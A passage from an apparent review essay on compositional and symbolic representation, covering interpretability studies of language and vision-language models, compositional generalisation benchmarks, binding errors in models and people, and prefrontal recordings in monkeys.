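- pen sun sun, key cup cup, box hat

The answer to both prompts is "hat", but "hat" is the A in the first prompt and the B in the second. The researchers copied the activity of particular heads from the second prompt into the first. If the activity carried the word "hat", the answer would stay the same. If it carried the variable B, the answer should become "box", which is wrong for both prompts. Copying the activity of heads in the early and middle layers pushed the output towards "box".

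This is strong evidence for variables in one simple task, but it doesn't show how much of the model's other reasoning uses them. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that Transformers trained from scratch on a similar task also develop the early heads, so these heads can form without training on huge amounts of ordinary text.

A network's processing can be compositional, as well as its representations. Lepori and colleagues trained image and language networks on rules with two parts, such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it". They then searched each network for a small set of connections that could detect one part of the rule but not the other, and removed it. In many networks, this impaired detection of "inside" more than detection of "touching", or the reverse, though most of the separations were imperfect.

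### Three readings of the evidence

McCoy and colleagues set out three positions on how symbols relate to neural networks. Eliminativists hold that theories of the mind can do without symbols, which are at best a rough description of what networks do. Implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can think systematically only by running a symbol system. Limitivists hold that networks approach symbol systems without quite reaching them, a view Smolensky put forward in 1988.

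The success of language models seems at first to favour the eliminativists. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) observes that some of the strongest evidence for symbols in the mind came from the way people combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly, and argues that modern networks show similar abilities. The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* goes further, arguing that symbol systems are mainly external tools, like written equations, and that people and networks learn to imitate them only approximately. Adults who learn something new may follow the systematic rule only 70% to 90% of the time, and professional mathematicians publish mistaken proofs. The essay also points out that an AI system reasoning in a formal language reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad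 in 2024, and one reasoning in ordinary language reached gold a year later.

These facts count against the idea that reasoning consists of formal proof steps. They don't show that the vectors inside a network lack constituents, since a system can reason in loose English and still have to represent who did what to whom. The edits to GPT-OSS are evidence that symbolic descriptions can identify real causes in a network. An eliminativist can still argue that the structure came from the people who wrote the training data, since they use symbols.

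An implementationalist can take the same edits as confirmation that successful networks contain symbols. McCoy and colleagues resist this because their formula matches the network only inexactly. The edits failed about one time in ten, and the formula's vectors for full stops were easier to decode than the real ones. But an edit can fail because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles, in which case the inexactness is in their formula and not in the network. Until someone can separate these two sources of error, the failed edits are only weak support for limitivism.

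The disagreement between limitivists and implementationalists depends on what the deviations from the formula do. If they are noise, a symbolic theory omits nothing important. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the deviations may help networks with the parts of language that don't follow strict rules. Their experiments couldn't show this, because a short conventional program could do every task perfectly. A better test would be to replace a model's vectors with the formula's on ordinary prose, where no such program exists, and see what the model can no longer do.

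## Does generalising to new combinations require separate directions?

The evidence from McCoy and colleagues concerns combinations that the networks had already met in training. A determinate format seems well suited to handling new ones. If colour and shape have separate cells, whatever reads "red" from the colour cells works equally well with any shape. Vectors that share cells might handle new combinations equally well if each part kept to its own direction, and a recent theorem seems to show that they can't otherwise.

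### Three conditions on reading a vector

The theorem comes from *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), which studies models that turn an image into a vector. Each image has several concepts, such as colour and shape, and each concept has several possible values, such as red and blue for colour. For each concept, a linear readout scores the possible values and picks the one with the highest score. The readouts train on only some combinations of values but have to identify the values correctly in all of them.

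Uselis and colleagues set three conditions. Divisibility requires every combination to have some region of the space where the readouts predict that combination. Transferability requires readouts trained on any permitted set of combinations to classify all the others correctly too. Stability requires the readouts to give the same probabilities whichever permitted set they were trained on. If a readout gives an image a 90% chance of being red after training on one permitted set, it must also do so after training on another.

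The theorem is for concepts with two values each and readouts that learn by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce errors. It holds under either of two rules about training sets. One permits any set with one more than half of the combinations, which for ten concepts is 513 out of 1,024. The other permits sets with one combination plus those that differ from it in a single concept, which is only 11. If all three conditions hold, the vector for an image with k concepts must be a sum

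z = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k,

where each uᵢ depends only on the value of concept i. In addition, the change in the vector from switching one concept must be orthogonal to the change from switching any other. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that vectors with this structure satisfy the conditions.

### Why the vectors form a rectangle

With two concepts, both rules permit any three of the four combinations. RS is the vector for a red square, RC for a red circle, BS for a blue square, and BC for a blue circle.

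Gradient descent eventually puts the boundary between red and blue in the middle of the widest possible gap between the examples. We can scale the colour score to be +1 at the red edge of this gap and −1 at the blue edge. If the training set is RS, BS and BC, RS is the only red example, so it must be on the edge and score +1. RC is the only red example in another training set, and stability keeps the boundary the same, so RC also scores +1. Both blue vectors score −1 for the same reason. Similarly, both squares have a shape score of +1 and both circles −1.

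If the training set is BS, RS and RC, the shortest arrow across the colour gap runs from BS to some point on the line between RS and RC. If the set is RS, BS and BC, it runs from some point on the line between BS and BC to RS. Stability makes these two arrows equal in length and direction, so the shape score must change by the same amount along both. The score is highest at squares, so it can't rise along the first arrow, which starts at a square, or fall along the second, which ends at one. It therefore doesn't change along either arrow, so the first ends exactly at RS and the second starts exactly at BS.

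The same arrow leads from BC to RC, so switching from blue to red adds the same vector whatever the shape. Each vector is therefore the sum of a colour part and a shape part. The colour arrow doesn't change the shape score, and the shape arrow is perpendicular to the shape boundary, so the two arrows are at right angles and the four vectors form a rectangle.

### Accuracy alone allows some slant

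A readout can fail on a new combination even when each vector is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. Suppose the blue square is at (0, 0), the red square at (1, 0), the blue circle at (0, 1) and the red circle at (1, 1). A readout trained on any three of these learns the same rule, which is to answer "red" if the first number is above 0.5. If both circles move one unit to the right, to (1, 1) and (2, 1), the vectors are still sums, but the colour and shape directions are now 45 degrees apart. A readout trained on everything except the blue circle still learns the same rule, so it classifies the blue circle as red.

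If we slide the circles by only 0.4, the arrows meet at 68 degrees. Readouts trained on any three combinations then identify the fourth correctly. The boundaries still shift depending on which combination is missing, which violates stability. So accuracy on new combinations doesn't require exact orthogonality, despite the paper's title. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation that may hold only approximately in practice. They also give examples of vectors from which linear readouts can identify every combination, even though a sum of parts accounts for as little as 32% of the variation.

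This fits Smolensky's result that linearly independent roles are enough for exact recovery, given the correct unbinding vectors. Right angles between vectors help when a system must learn to read them from incomplete examples.

Even exact orthogonality wouldn't require separate cells, because we can rotate the rectangle, just as we can rotate the patterns for "cat" and "dog", without changing the readouts' answers. The theorem therefore doesn't support Pineda's determinate format, though it does limit how much concepts can overlap.

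Uselis and colleagues also prove that k concepts need at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has. The values of one concept can lie along a single line, as sizes might from small to large, so ten concepts with a hundred values each could fit into ten dimensions. If each value's score can take only two levels, one when the value is present and another when it is absent, k concepts with n values each need at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions, or 991 in this example. The bound of k dimensions resembles the limit Olah found by counting the states of binary units.

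### How close image models come

Uselis and colleagues tested three families of trained models. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with captions, while DINO learns from images alone. The test images varied in known ways. One set showed simple shapes that varied in six concepts, including colour, size and position, giving 180,000 combinations.

To estimate the part of the vector that belongs to a value such as "red", they averaged the vectors of all the red images. They then checked how well sums of these parts reproduced the vectors. They looked only at directions that the readouts use, and rescaled them so that a few large ones couldn't dominate the result. The sums accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation, so roughly half of it does not fit the theorem's structure. A random baseline accounted for 12% to 42%, and each model beat the baseline on each set of images.

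The directions were closer to the ideal. The average size of the cosine between different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. A cosine of zero means a right angle, and 0.1 means an angle of about 84 degrees. A cosine of 0.1 is still several times the average for random directions in a thousand dimensions, so the models could have separated the concepts further.

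The researchers then trained readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. On all three sets of images, models whose vectors were closer to sums were more accurate, and this remained true when the researchers changed the share of combinations used for training. However, this is a correlation between models, and better models might have both vectors closer to sums and higher accuracy for some other reason. Some models may also have already seen the test combinations, because they had trained on huge collections of images from the web. To reduce this problem, the researchers repeated the test using captions as readouts and combinations unlikely to be in those collections, and found the same trend.

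An earlier study by the same three researchers, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), controlled which combinations the networks saw during training. Accuracy fell by between 27% and 95% on unseen combinations. Networks did better when each concept had more values, even with the same number of training images.

The theorem covers only part of what people mean by composition. It applies only to the layer that a linear readout uses, so earlier layers may have any format, and a non-linear readout might not need this structure. It also treats an image as a list of concepts, without recording which property belongs to which object or how the objects are related. A cat on a person and a person on a cat can have the same list. To represent these differences, a system needs binding as well as separate directions.

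### What a fixed representation can learn

A system also has to do something with the parts once it has identified them. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, assume that the parts already have orthogonal directions. A fixed transformation then mixes them, and only a linear readout learns. They prove that such a model can only add up values that it has learned for single parts and for groups of parts that occurred together in training. They call this conjunction-wise additivity. For an input with two parts, a and b, the model's answer on a training example is

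f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b).

For a new pair the last term drops out, because the model had no examples from which to learn it.

Adding f₁ and f₂ is enough for some tasks, such as finding the total price of two items, but not for judging whether two items belong to the same group. Suppose A, B and C form one group and D, E and F another, and the model learns from some pairs that A matches B, B matches C, and so on. It should then accept the new pairs A–C and D–F and reject A–F and D–C. But the scores of the two pairs it should accept, f₁(A) + f₂(C) and f₁(D) + f₂(F), have the same total as the scores of the two it should reject, f₁(A) + f₂(F) and f₁(D) + f₂(C). Adding therefore cannot separate them, for the same reason that no linear readout could select black circles and white triangles from Thorpe's code.

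Even where addition is the right method, a model can learn the wrong values. Lippl and Stachenfeld gave models pairs of items with hidden values from −4 to 4 and trained them to give the sum. Because the models could also use f₁₂ to memorise particular pairs, they gave the single items too little credit. On new pairs, the theory predicts the true sum multiplied by

m = ps / (1 + (p − 2)s),

where p is the number of items that the model saw paired with every other item, and s measures how prominent each single item is in the representation. The maximum for s is ½, when the representation has nothing specific to the pair. If s is 0.4 and p is 1, m is ⅔, so 3 + 4 comes out as about 4.7. With p = 3, it comes out as 6.

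Shortcuts cause a different failure. In another task, a signal determined which of two features the model should use to choose a category. In the hardest version, the training examples left out every combination in which the first feature indicated category 2 and the second indicated category 1. In the remaining examples, the signal alone predicted the answer two-thirds of the time. Some models relied on this shortcut, memorised the exceptions, and were wrong on every new combination. Others, whose representations made pairs of parts more prominent, were right on all of them.

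Deep networks trained on images of digits and everyday objects made the same kinds of errors. But networks that could change their internal representations solved the problem with groups. Their hidden units developed identical weights for items in the same group, so what they learned about A and B also applied to A and C. In this case, generalising required the network to represent A and C as alike in one respect. Giving every item a separate direction would have hindered generalisation if the network couldn't build shared directions from the separate ones.

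### The record on SCAN and COGS

Researchers have tested compositional generalisation in language mainly with artificial tasks. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, in which a network converts commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into actions such as JUMP JUMP LTURN. The test commands combine familiar words in new ways or require longer sequences than those in training. According to *CompoST* (2025), early networks succeeded only when the test sequences were very similar to the training ones.

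COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen introduced in 2020, tests whether a network can translate English sentences into a logical notation that represents their meaning. For example, a network might have to interpret "hedgehog" as an object after being trained on it only as a subject. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that Transformers originally scored 96% to 99% on sentences like those in training and 16% to 35% on new combinations.

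In 2023, Lake and Baroni showed that meta-learning could help networks generalise to new combinations. Griffiths and colleagues explain that the network trains on many small learning problems instead of a single large one. Each problem has a few study examples and some questions that require combining parts of those examples in new ways. A made-up word might mean "jump" in one problem and "turn left" in the next, so the network has to work out its meaning from the examples rather than memorise it. After training, it can tackle a new problem without changing its weights. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) reports that meta-learning methods take Transformers above 70% on the hardest parts of SCAN and COGS. Other methods come close to 100%, but need extra training data or special architectures.

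These successes count against the claim that networks need separate symbols to generalise to new combinations. They also show that a standard architecture is not enough by itself, since the same kind of network can succeed or fail depending on its training.

More recent language models still do poorly on some of these tests. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on each task. The models scored 81% to 84% on COGS and 69% to 79% on new SCAN commands with "turn left", but only 12% to 23% on longer SCAN sequences. The higher scores mostly came from rewarding the model for a correct complete answer, instead of the usual method of training it to predict each word of the answer. The two methods did about equally well when the models were allowed several attempts per question,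 which suggests that a model trained the usual way can often produce the right answer even when that answer isn't its most likely one. Both models date from 2024, so these scores don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

### When the parts affect one another

In SCAN, the command states which actions to take, and "jump" adds the same action whatever comes before or after it. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) introduces a test without these simplifications. The network sees two six-by-six boards of digits and must find a series of moves that turns the first into the second. Each move shifts a row or column, swaps it with a neighbouring one, or rotates a small block, and a later move can undo or hide the effect of an earlier one.

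Their largest network, with 88 million parameters and 30 million training examples, solved 79.6% of new problems built from random moves, but only 55.3% of those designed to include moves that interact, and 15.8% of the hardest third. The gap remained when the solutions were no longer than those in training. It almost disappeared when Qi and colleagues limited the interactions or supplied all but the last move. These were small networks trained only on these problems, so the results don't carry over directly to large language models. But the results show that a network can combine moves well when their effects are nearly independent and still fail when it has to learn how they interact.

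One remedy is to divide the problem outside the network. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) reports that current language models are still unreliable at solving new problems made of familiar ones, even though they do some tasks better than any person. The researchers trained a model to work inside a program, called a harness, that keeps a long text outside the model's input. The model writes code that splits the text into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of a language model, and combines the answers.

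After training on short tasks, this system did nearly as well on versions 2 to 64 times longer, while the same model without the harness improved less. Its method also transferred to new subjects, for example from finding opinions in social media posts to finding errors in transcripts of language models. On tasks that ordinary code could solve, simpler harnesses generalised too. The separate calls mattered most when each piece required judgement, such as deciding what a question was about.

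The harness stores intermediate results as separate items in a computer program, which is close to a determinate format. A defender of determinacy can fairly cite this as evidence that separate storage makes composition more reliable. But the model that reads each piece and writes the code still uses overlapping vectors, so the example supports combining the two formats.

### Compositional representations that fail on new combinations

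McCoy and colleagues found role-and-filler structure throughout the networks they examined, but similar networks often make mistakes when the word "hedgehog" appears in a new role. They suggest that a network may develop compositional vectors only for the combinations it was trained on.

They illustrate this with word2vec, a method that gives each word a fixed vector in a table. The step from "man" to "woman" can be nearly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so the vectors have a compositional pattern. If "queen" had never occurred in the training text, its position could still be estimated from the other three vectors. But the table would have no entry for it, and the method would have no way to compute one, because the pattern is in the stored vectors and not in the process that produces them.

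A trained network is not a simple table, and McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the same explanation applies. The network could also build the right vector and fail when using it. Lippl and Stachenfeld's models had perfectly separated parts for every combination, new or old, and still failed when the readout learned a shortcut. One could test which happens with "hedgehog" by computing the vector for "hedgehog as object" from the network's other vectors and substituting it for the network's own. If the network then answered correctly, the fault would be in how it builds the vector. If not, the fault would more likely be in how it uses the vector.

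A network that builds good vectors only for familiar combinations isn't functionally compositional in van Gelder's sense, even if those vectors are orderly, because its method of building them isn't general.

### What symbols still explain

Griffiths and colleagues argue that people's ability to combine familiar parts no longer shows, on its own, that the mind works with symbols, because networks now have much of that ability too. People also fall short of the symbolic ideal. Like language models, they judge the validity of an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, and networks trained by meta-learning match the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do.

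Griffiths and colleagues still give symbols a role, which they describe using the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, while the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to reach its answers. The grammar of SCAN, for instance, explains why JUMP JUMP LTURN is the right answer to "jump twice and turn left", but a network or a person may not get that answer by applying the grammar's rules. Griffiths and colleagues argue that symbols explain a great deal at the computational level, but that claiming a system uses them at the algorithmic level requires new evidence, such as a detailed account of the mechanism.

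The edits to GPT-OSS are evidence of this kind for constituents, though not for constituents with memory of their own.

A classicist can object that the networks learned from human-made language, computer code and mathematics. If human minds needed symbols to create these systems, a network that imitates the results doesn't show that minds can do without symbols. Griffiths and colleagues accept that such training seems critical to the networks' success, and that language models learn from trillions of words while a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million. They reply that people also grow up surrounded by symbolic systems, especially at school. Networks trained on about as much data as a child receives would be a fairer test, but so far these have not shown strong symbolic abilities.

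## How brains and vision models confuse or separate overlapping parts

Separate directions for colour and shape help a system recognise a new combination, but they don't show which colour goes with which shape when there are two objects. If a system has one unit for each colour and each shape, as in one of Thorpe's codes, a red square and a blue circle turn on the same four units as a blue square and a red circle. Keeping track of which features belong to the same object is called the binding problem.

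The problem arises because a compositional code uses the same unit for "red" in every red thing. A conjunctive code avoids this by giving each combination its own pattern, as Thorpe's local code does with one unit for each coloured shape. But with one unit per combination, ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes would take 1,000 units instead of 30.

### Illusory conjunctions in people

People sometimes make the errors we would expect from a compositional code. In 1982, the psychologists Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt tested this with brief displays. *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres* describes how, after a flash of blue As and red Bs with a masking pattern before and after, observers quite often report a blue B or a red A, an error called an illusory conjunction. They less often report a green A or a blue D, which would include a color or letter that wasn't in the display.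 We would expect more errors of that kind if observers had seen the letters badly and guessed. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, gives the rate of illusory conjunctions as up to 30% of trials in some laboratory conditions.

Treisman proposed that the visual system registers colours and shapes separately, across the whole scene at once. Attention then moves from place to place and joins the features at each one. If so, people should take longer to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts when there are more letters, because they have to check them in turn. Treisman found this pattern in her experiments. A green letter among only red ones, however, stands out no matter how many red letters there are.

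These errors are better established than the role of attention in them. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory Conjunctions*, questioned whether inattention matters. Other experimenters found more errors between letters of similar colours than between letters of very different colours, so how much the features overlap also seems to matter.

### The same errors in vision-language models

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, found that the errors of vision-language models, which handle both images and text, follow the pattern of the binding problem. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether a picture contained a certain object among 4 to 50 others. The models were always right when the target was the only green object among red circles. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about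 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number rose. The number of objects therefore can't be the only cause of the errors.

In another test, the models had to list every object in a scene. Campbell and colleagues counted the "feature triplets" in each scene, meaning sets of three objects where two share a colour and two share a shape. For example, given a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, a system that loses track of which colour goes with which shape could report a yellow X. The models made more errors on scenes with more triplets, and so did models that generate images from descriptions.

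The researchers gave the models a puzzle with three pairs of shapes, either in one picture or in three. Separating the objects into three pictures helped. GPT-4v identified all the features correctly in 85% of puzzles and solved 91% when there was one picture, compared with 100% and 99% when there were three. Gemini Ultra 1.5 listed every feature correctly in both versions but solved only 56% with one picture and 60% with three, so binding was not its main difficulty.

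The counting results are harder to interpret. The models counted up to about five objects well but did much worse with six or more. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were alike. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference, but swapping features between identical red circles would change nothing. Miscounting them seems closer to Jackendoff's problem of two, in which adding a pattern to itself strengthens the pattern without creating a second token.

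Campbell and colleagues also argue that binding errors imply a compositional code, because a conjunctive code would have no interference. But a conjunctive code avoids interference only if the patterns for different combinations don't overlap. Thorpe's dense code gives each coloured shape its own pattern, yet two patterns together can look like a third. The triplets are better evidence, because they link the errors to recombinations of features that are present. But the four models were proprietary, so the researchers couldn't examine their vectors.

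### What the models' vectors look like

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, on pictures of a single letter that varied in colour and shape, with four options for each. For each of the 16 combinations, they averaged the model's vectors over 81 positions in the picture, then measured how similar the averages were. In an ideal conjunctive code, each combination resembles only itself, whereas in an ideal compositional code, a red L also partly resembles a red T and a blue L. The model's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

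The ideal compositional and conjunctive patterns resemble each other. If objects that share one feature have a similarity of ½, the two patterns have a correlation of 0.63, so a perfectly compositional code would have scored the same against the conjunctive pattern. The second figure therefore doesn't show that the code is partly conjunctive.

This overlap affects the model's attention, the weights that determine which parts of the image contribute to the answer. When Haputhanthri and colleagues tested the model on finding a target, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

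Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, found similar codes in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. They estimated a concept vector for each of 36 coloured shapes by averaging the activity for pictures of that shape and subtracting the overall average. To test whether the models use these directions, they removed a picture's component along one vector and put the same amount along another:

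h′ = h − (h · v_A)v_A + (h · v_A)v_B.

With vectors for single colours, this made the models report a real object's new colour, such as a blue rose instead of a red one, in 85% to 96% of attempts. Changing one coloured shape into another without affecting a third object was harder, and worked in 78% of attempts in Qwen, 75% in Gemma and 36% in InternVL. Directions from a classifier trained to detect each colour changed the reported colour in only 3.7% of attempts in Qwen and Gemma, another example of a readout differing from what a network uses.

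Savietto and colleagues then gave the models search tasks with up to 40 shapes. For each picture, they found the distractor whose concept vector was most similar to the target's. As this similarity rose, the models more often missed targets that were present (similarity and accuracy correlated at −0.90 to −0.97) and reported targets that were absent (−0.69 to −0.88).

These correlations are less impressive than they look, partly because they are between averages over groups of trials, which removes much of the scatter. The similarities also fall into clusters, depending on whether two objects share a colour, a shape or neither. The measure may therefore reflect little more than whether some distractor shares a feature with the target, which Campbell and colleagues had already found to matter. A second task avoids this clustering by using colours that vary continuously. The models had to choose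 which of several colours was closest to a given colour. Similarity between concept vectors predicted their confidence better than distance on the colour wheel did, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 compared with 0.60 to 0.66.

### Measuring binding in bits

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model lost the information about which features go together or failed to use it. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines binding information as the information a representation contains about which objects are present. If a picture contains a square and a circle, one red and one blue, there are two ways to pair the colors with the shapes. If both are equally likely, identifying the correct pairing takes one bit of information, and a list of the features provides none of it.

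Huang and colleagues trained several kinds of readout on DINOv2, which divides an image into patches and produces a vector for each patch and one summary vector for the whole image. Their test pictures had 18 objects in six colours and six shapes. Specifying the objects took 39.9 bits, seven of which specified which colours and shapes were present.

| Vectors and readout | Share of all object information | Share beyond the list of features |
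|---|---|---|
| Summary, linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary, quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary, deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patches, attention and quadratic | 92.2% | 94.1% |

A linear readout of the summary vector recovers almost nothing about which features go together. The quadratic readout, which can multiply numbers in the vector together, does nearly as well as a deep network. A simpler version that multiplies a reading of the colour by a reading of the shape loses only another 2.4 bits. So the summary vector is more than a sum of features. Over half the binding information is missing, but products can recover much of what the vector does hold, as one might expect from Smolensky's scheme.

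The patch vectors retain nearly all of this information. Colour and shape can share the units of one patch without confusion because different objects are usually in different patches. Language models similarly keep words at separate positions, and they also add a tag to each word. But Huang and colleagues point out that a readout shows only what can be extracted from the vectors, and the model may not use it.

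### Locations as indices

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found a step at which a model can fail to use an object's location. They gave Qwen2-VL a picture and a caption that described all but one of the objects, and the model had to describe the remaining one. Some attention heads in its middle layers compute that object's location, and heads in later layers use the location to retrieve the object's colour and shape.

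The location therefore works as an index, like the binding tags in language models. To test this, the researchers estimated the average difference between the vectors at two locations and used it to swap the indices of two objects, leaving their features in place. When asked the colour of one object, the model tended to give the colour of the other. The swap was 93% to 99% effective in the layers that fetch features and much less effective in earlier layers.

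These indices were weaker when objects shared features. With nine objects, accuracy was 99% if every object had its own colour and shape, but 89% if the objects were all the combinations of three colours and three shapes. Assouel and colleagues replaced the weak index with an average index for the same location, taken from pictures without shared features, and accuracy rose to 94%. With 16 objects, accuracy was 79% without shared features and 59% with them, and the replacement raised it to 70%. Weak indices therefore explain about half of the loss. The researchers don't know why shared features weaken them.

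### A proposed law

Some researchers think that representations that generalise unavoidably lead to errors like these. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, try to derive this mathematically. A system holds two items in memory and receives a third, called the probe. In the identification test, the probe is a copy of one of the items and the system has to choose which. In the similarity test, the probe is new and the system has to choose the item closest to it, such as the nearer of two shades.

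In the simplest version, the system registers two items as similar if they are within some distance of each other, and otherwise registers no similarity. Let b be the share of all possible items within that distance of a probe.

In the identification test, the correct item always registers as similar. The other item does too with probability b, in which case the system has to guess and is wrong half the time. The probability of a correct identification is therefore

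p_I = 1 − b/2.

In the similarity test, the system knows the answer if exactly one item is within the distance, which has probability 2b(1 − b). Otherwise it guesses. Adding the two cases gives

p_S = 2b(1 − b) + ½[1 − 2b(1 − b)] = ½ + b − b².

If some regions are more crowded than others, b varies between probes. We then use the average of b in both formulas and subtract the variance of b from p_S.

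| b | Identification | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 59% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 66% |

Widening the range of similarity improves similarity judgements and harms identification until b reaches ½. Beyond that, both get worse. With n items in memory, the probability of a correct identification becomes

(1 − (1 − b)ⁿ)/(nb),

which is close to 1/(nb) when n is large. At b = ½, it falls from 75% for two items to 47% for four and 25% for eight.

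Nurisso and colleagues trained small networks, adapted from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, to judge the similarity of points on a circle. The formulas above predicted the networks' behaviour only roughly, but a version in which similarity decreases steadily with distance fit well. When a larger network that classified photographs of birds was trained with more weight on evolutionary relationships, it became better at judging those relationships but worse at identifying species.

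The law depends on limited precision. If a system could register even the faintest similarity exactly, it could do both tasks almost perfectly. "Generalisation" here means judging which item is nearer, not handling a new combination of familiar parts. Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes non-compositional representations. The model therefore helps explain why similar items interfere, but it doesn't prove that compositional codes must cause binding errors.

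### Pointing at one object at a time

Even if the law holds, it limits only how many items a system can handle at once. A system could also handle them one by one, as Treisman thought people do. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested this by training one version of Qwen2.5-VL to answer immediately and another to first write down each object's coordinates, then its shape and colour.

For the search task, they trained both versions on pictures of 50 objects with at most one target, then tested them on combinations that had not been targets in training. Both were almost perfect on pictures with one target, but only the pointing version remained accurate when there were more. Extra targets should make the search easier, so the other version had probably learned a shortcut.

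The training pictures for counting had at most ten objects. The pointing version still did well with 11 to 15, while the accuracy of the version that answered immediately dropped to 0% for larger numbers. Both versions struggled on real photographs, even with the numbers they had trained on, although the pointing version still generalised better. Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors, but their evidence is strongest for artificial pictures.

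To check whether a model that writes objects' coordinates also attends to one object at a time, the researchers studied Molmo, which its developers had already trained to point. While Molmo wrote an object's coordinates, its attention was centred on that object, most closely in layer 19. Replacing the attention for one object with the attention for another made the model more likely to write the second object's coordinates. A small group of attention heads in layer 19 produced much of this effect.

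Molmo also keeps track of its progress. When the researchers replaced its attention with that for a later object in the sequence, it skipped the objects in between and continued from the later one. When they used an earlier object instead, it didn't start again from that point.

The pointing version of Qwen still uses the same units for every red object, but at different times. It also writes a list in which each object has its own words, so the list is unambiguous even though the vectors are not. This takes time, since a picture of 50 objects may need 50 steps.

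### How neurons hold several items at once

Brains can't always handle items one at a time, because some tasks require holding several in memory together. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes an experiment in which six targets were arranged in a hexagon and monkeys saw three of them light up in sequence. After a delay, the monkeys had to look at those three in the same order. During the delay, activity in the prefrontal cortex split into three two-dimensional subspaces, one for each place in the sequence. A subspace is a set of directions in the space of all the neurons' activity. The three subspaces were nearly orthogonal, and each had its own hexagonal arrangement of the target locations.

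According to *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, the subspaces for different places in a sequence are active simultaneously, so the items overlap in time but have separate directions. A tensor product with orthogonal roles has the same arrangement, with locations as fillers and places in the sequence as roles. With six locations and three places, there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible sequences if no location repeats, but only 6 × 3 = 18 pairings of a location with a place.

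It is less clear whether the items also share neurons. Orthogonal subspaces can come from separate groups of neurons, like Smolensky's registers, or from different directions in the activity of the same neurons. *A mechanistic theory* describes the subspaces as separate populations. It also reports that individual neurons respond to a combination of location and place in the sequence, such as the top target in second place. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, and each such neuron is like one cell in Smolensky's grid of fillers and roles. A code can therefore look conjunctive in single neurons and still be compositional across the population, if the locations have the same arrangement in each subspace.

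When two items are stored in orthogonal subspaces, a readout for the first doesn't work for the second. The monkey brain seems to deal with this by moving the item it needs. *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity* discusses recordings from monkeys that held items in memory and only later received a cue about which one mattered. Before the cue, the items were on orthogonal axes. After it, activity for the chosen item rotated into a common subspace, where the same readout could work for whichever item was chosen. This is similar to unbinding a filler from its role. An artificial network trained on the task developed the same rotation, but only when the cue was fully reliable.

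The brain can also encode one item along different directions for different uses. *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation* reports two subspaces in the lateral prefrontal cortex that carried information about where a target had been. One carried it throughout the trial and probably served memory. The other carried it only after a distracting stimulus had disappeared, when the animal could begin to prepare an eye movement. From then on both subspaces carried the information, but their directions were largely independent.

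Sharing directions can help when items don't have to be active together. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* describes a task with two tones in succession, each high or low. Activity changed in a similar direction from low to high for both tones, so one boundary could separate high from low for both. In the medial prefrontal cortex, more overlap between subspaces was correlated with better performance, but this doesn't show that the overlap caused the improvement. The same subspace also wasn't used when the animals heard the tones without having to do anything. Still, the study suggests that brains may reuse directions for items at different times and use separate directions for items that have to be held together.

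### Adding a colour to a shape

*Neural Mechanism of Compositional Generalization* (Liang, Klein-Flugge and Summerfield, 2025), a study from Oxford, looked more directly at how human brains combine symbols. Participants learned to use pictures, such as a cyan crab, to locate hidden treasure. For example, the shape determined how far across the treasure was, and the colour determined how far up. After learning some of the combinations, 41 of the 56 participants could work out the others without feedback. The researchers then scanned their brains with functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen.

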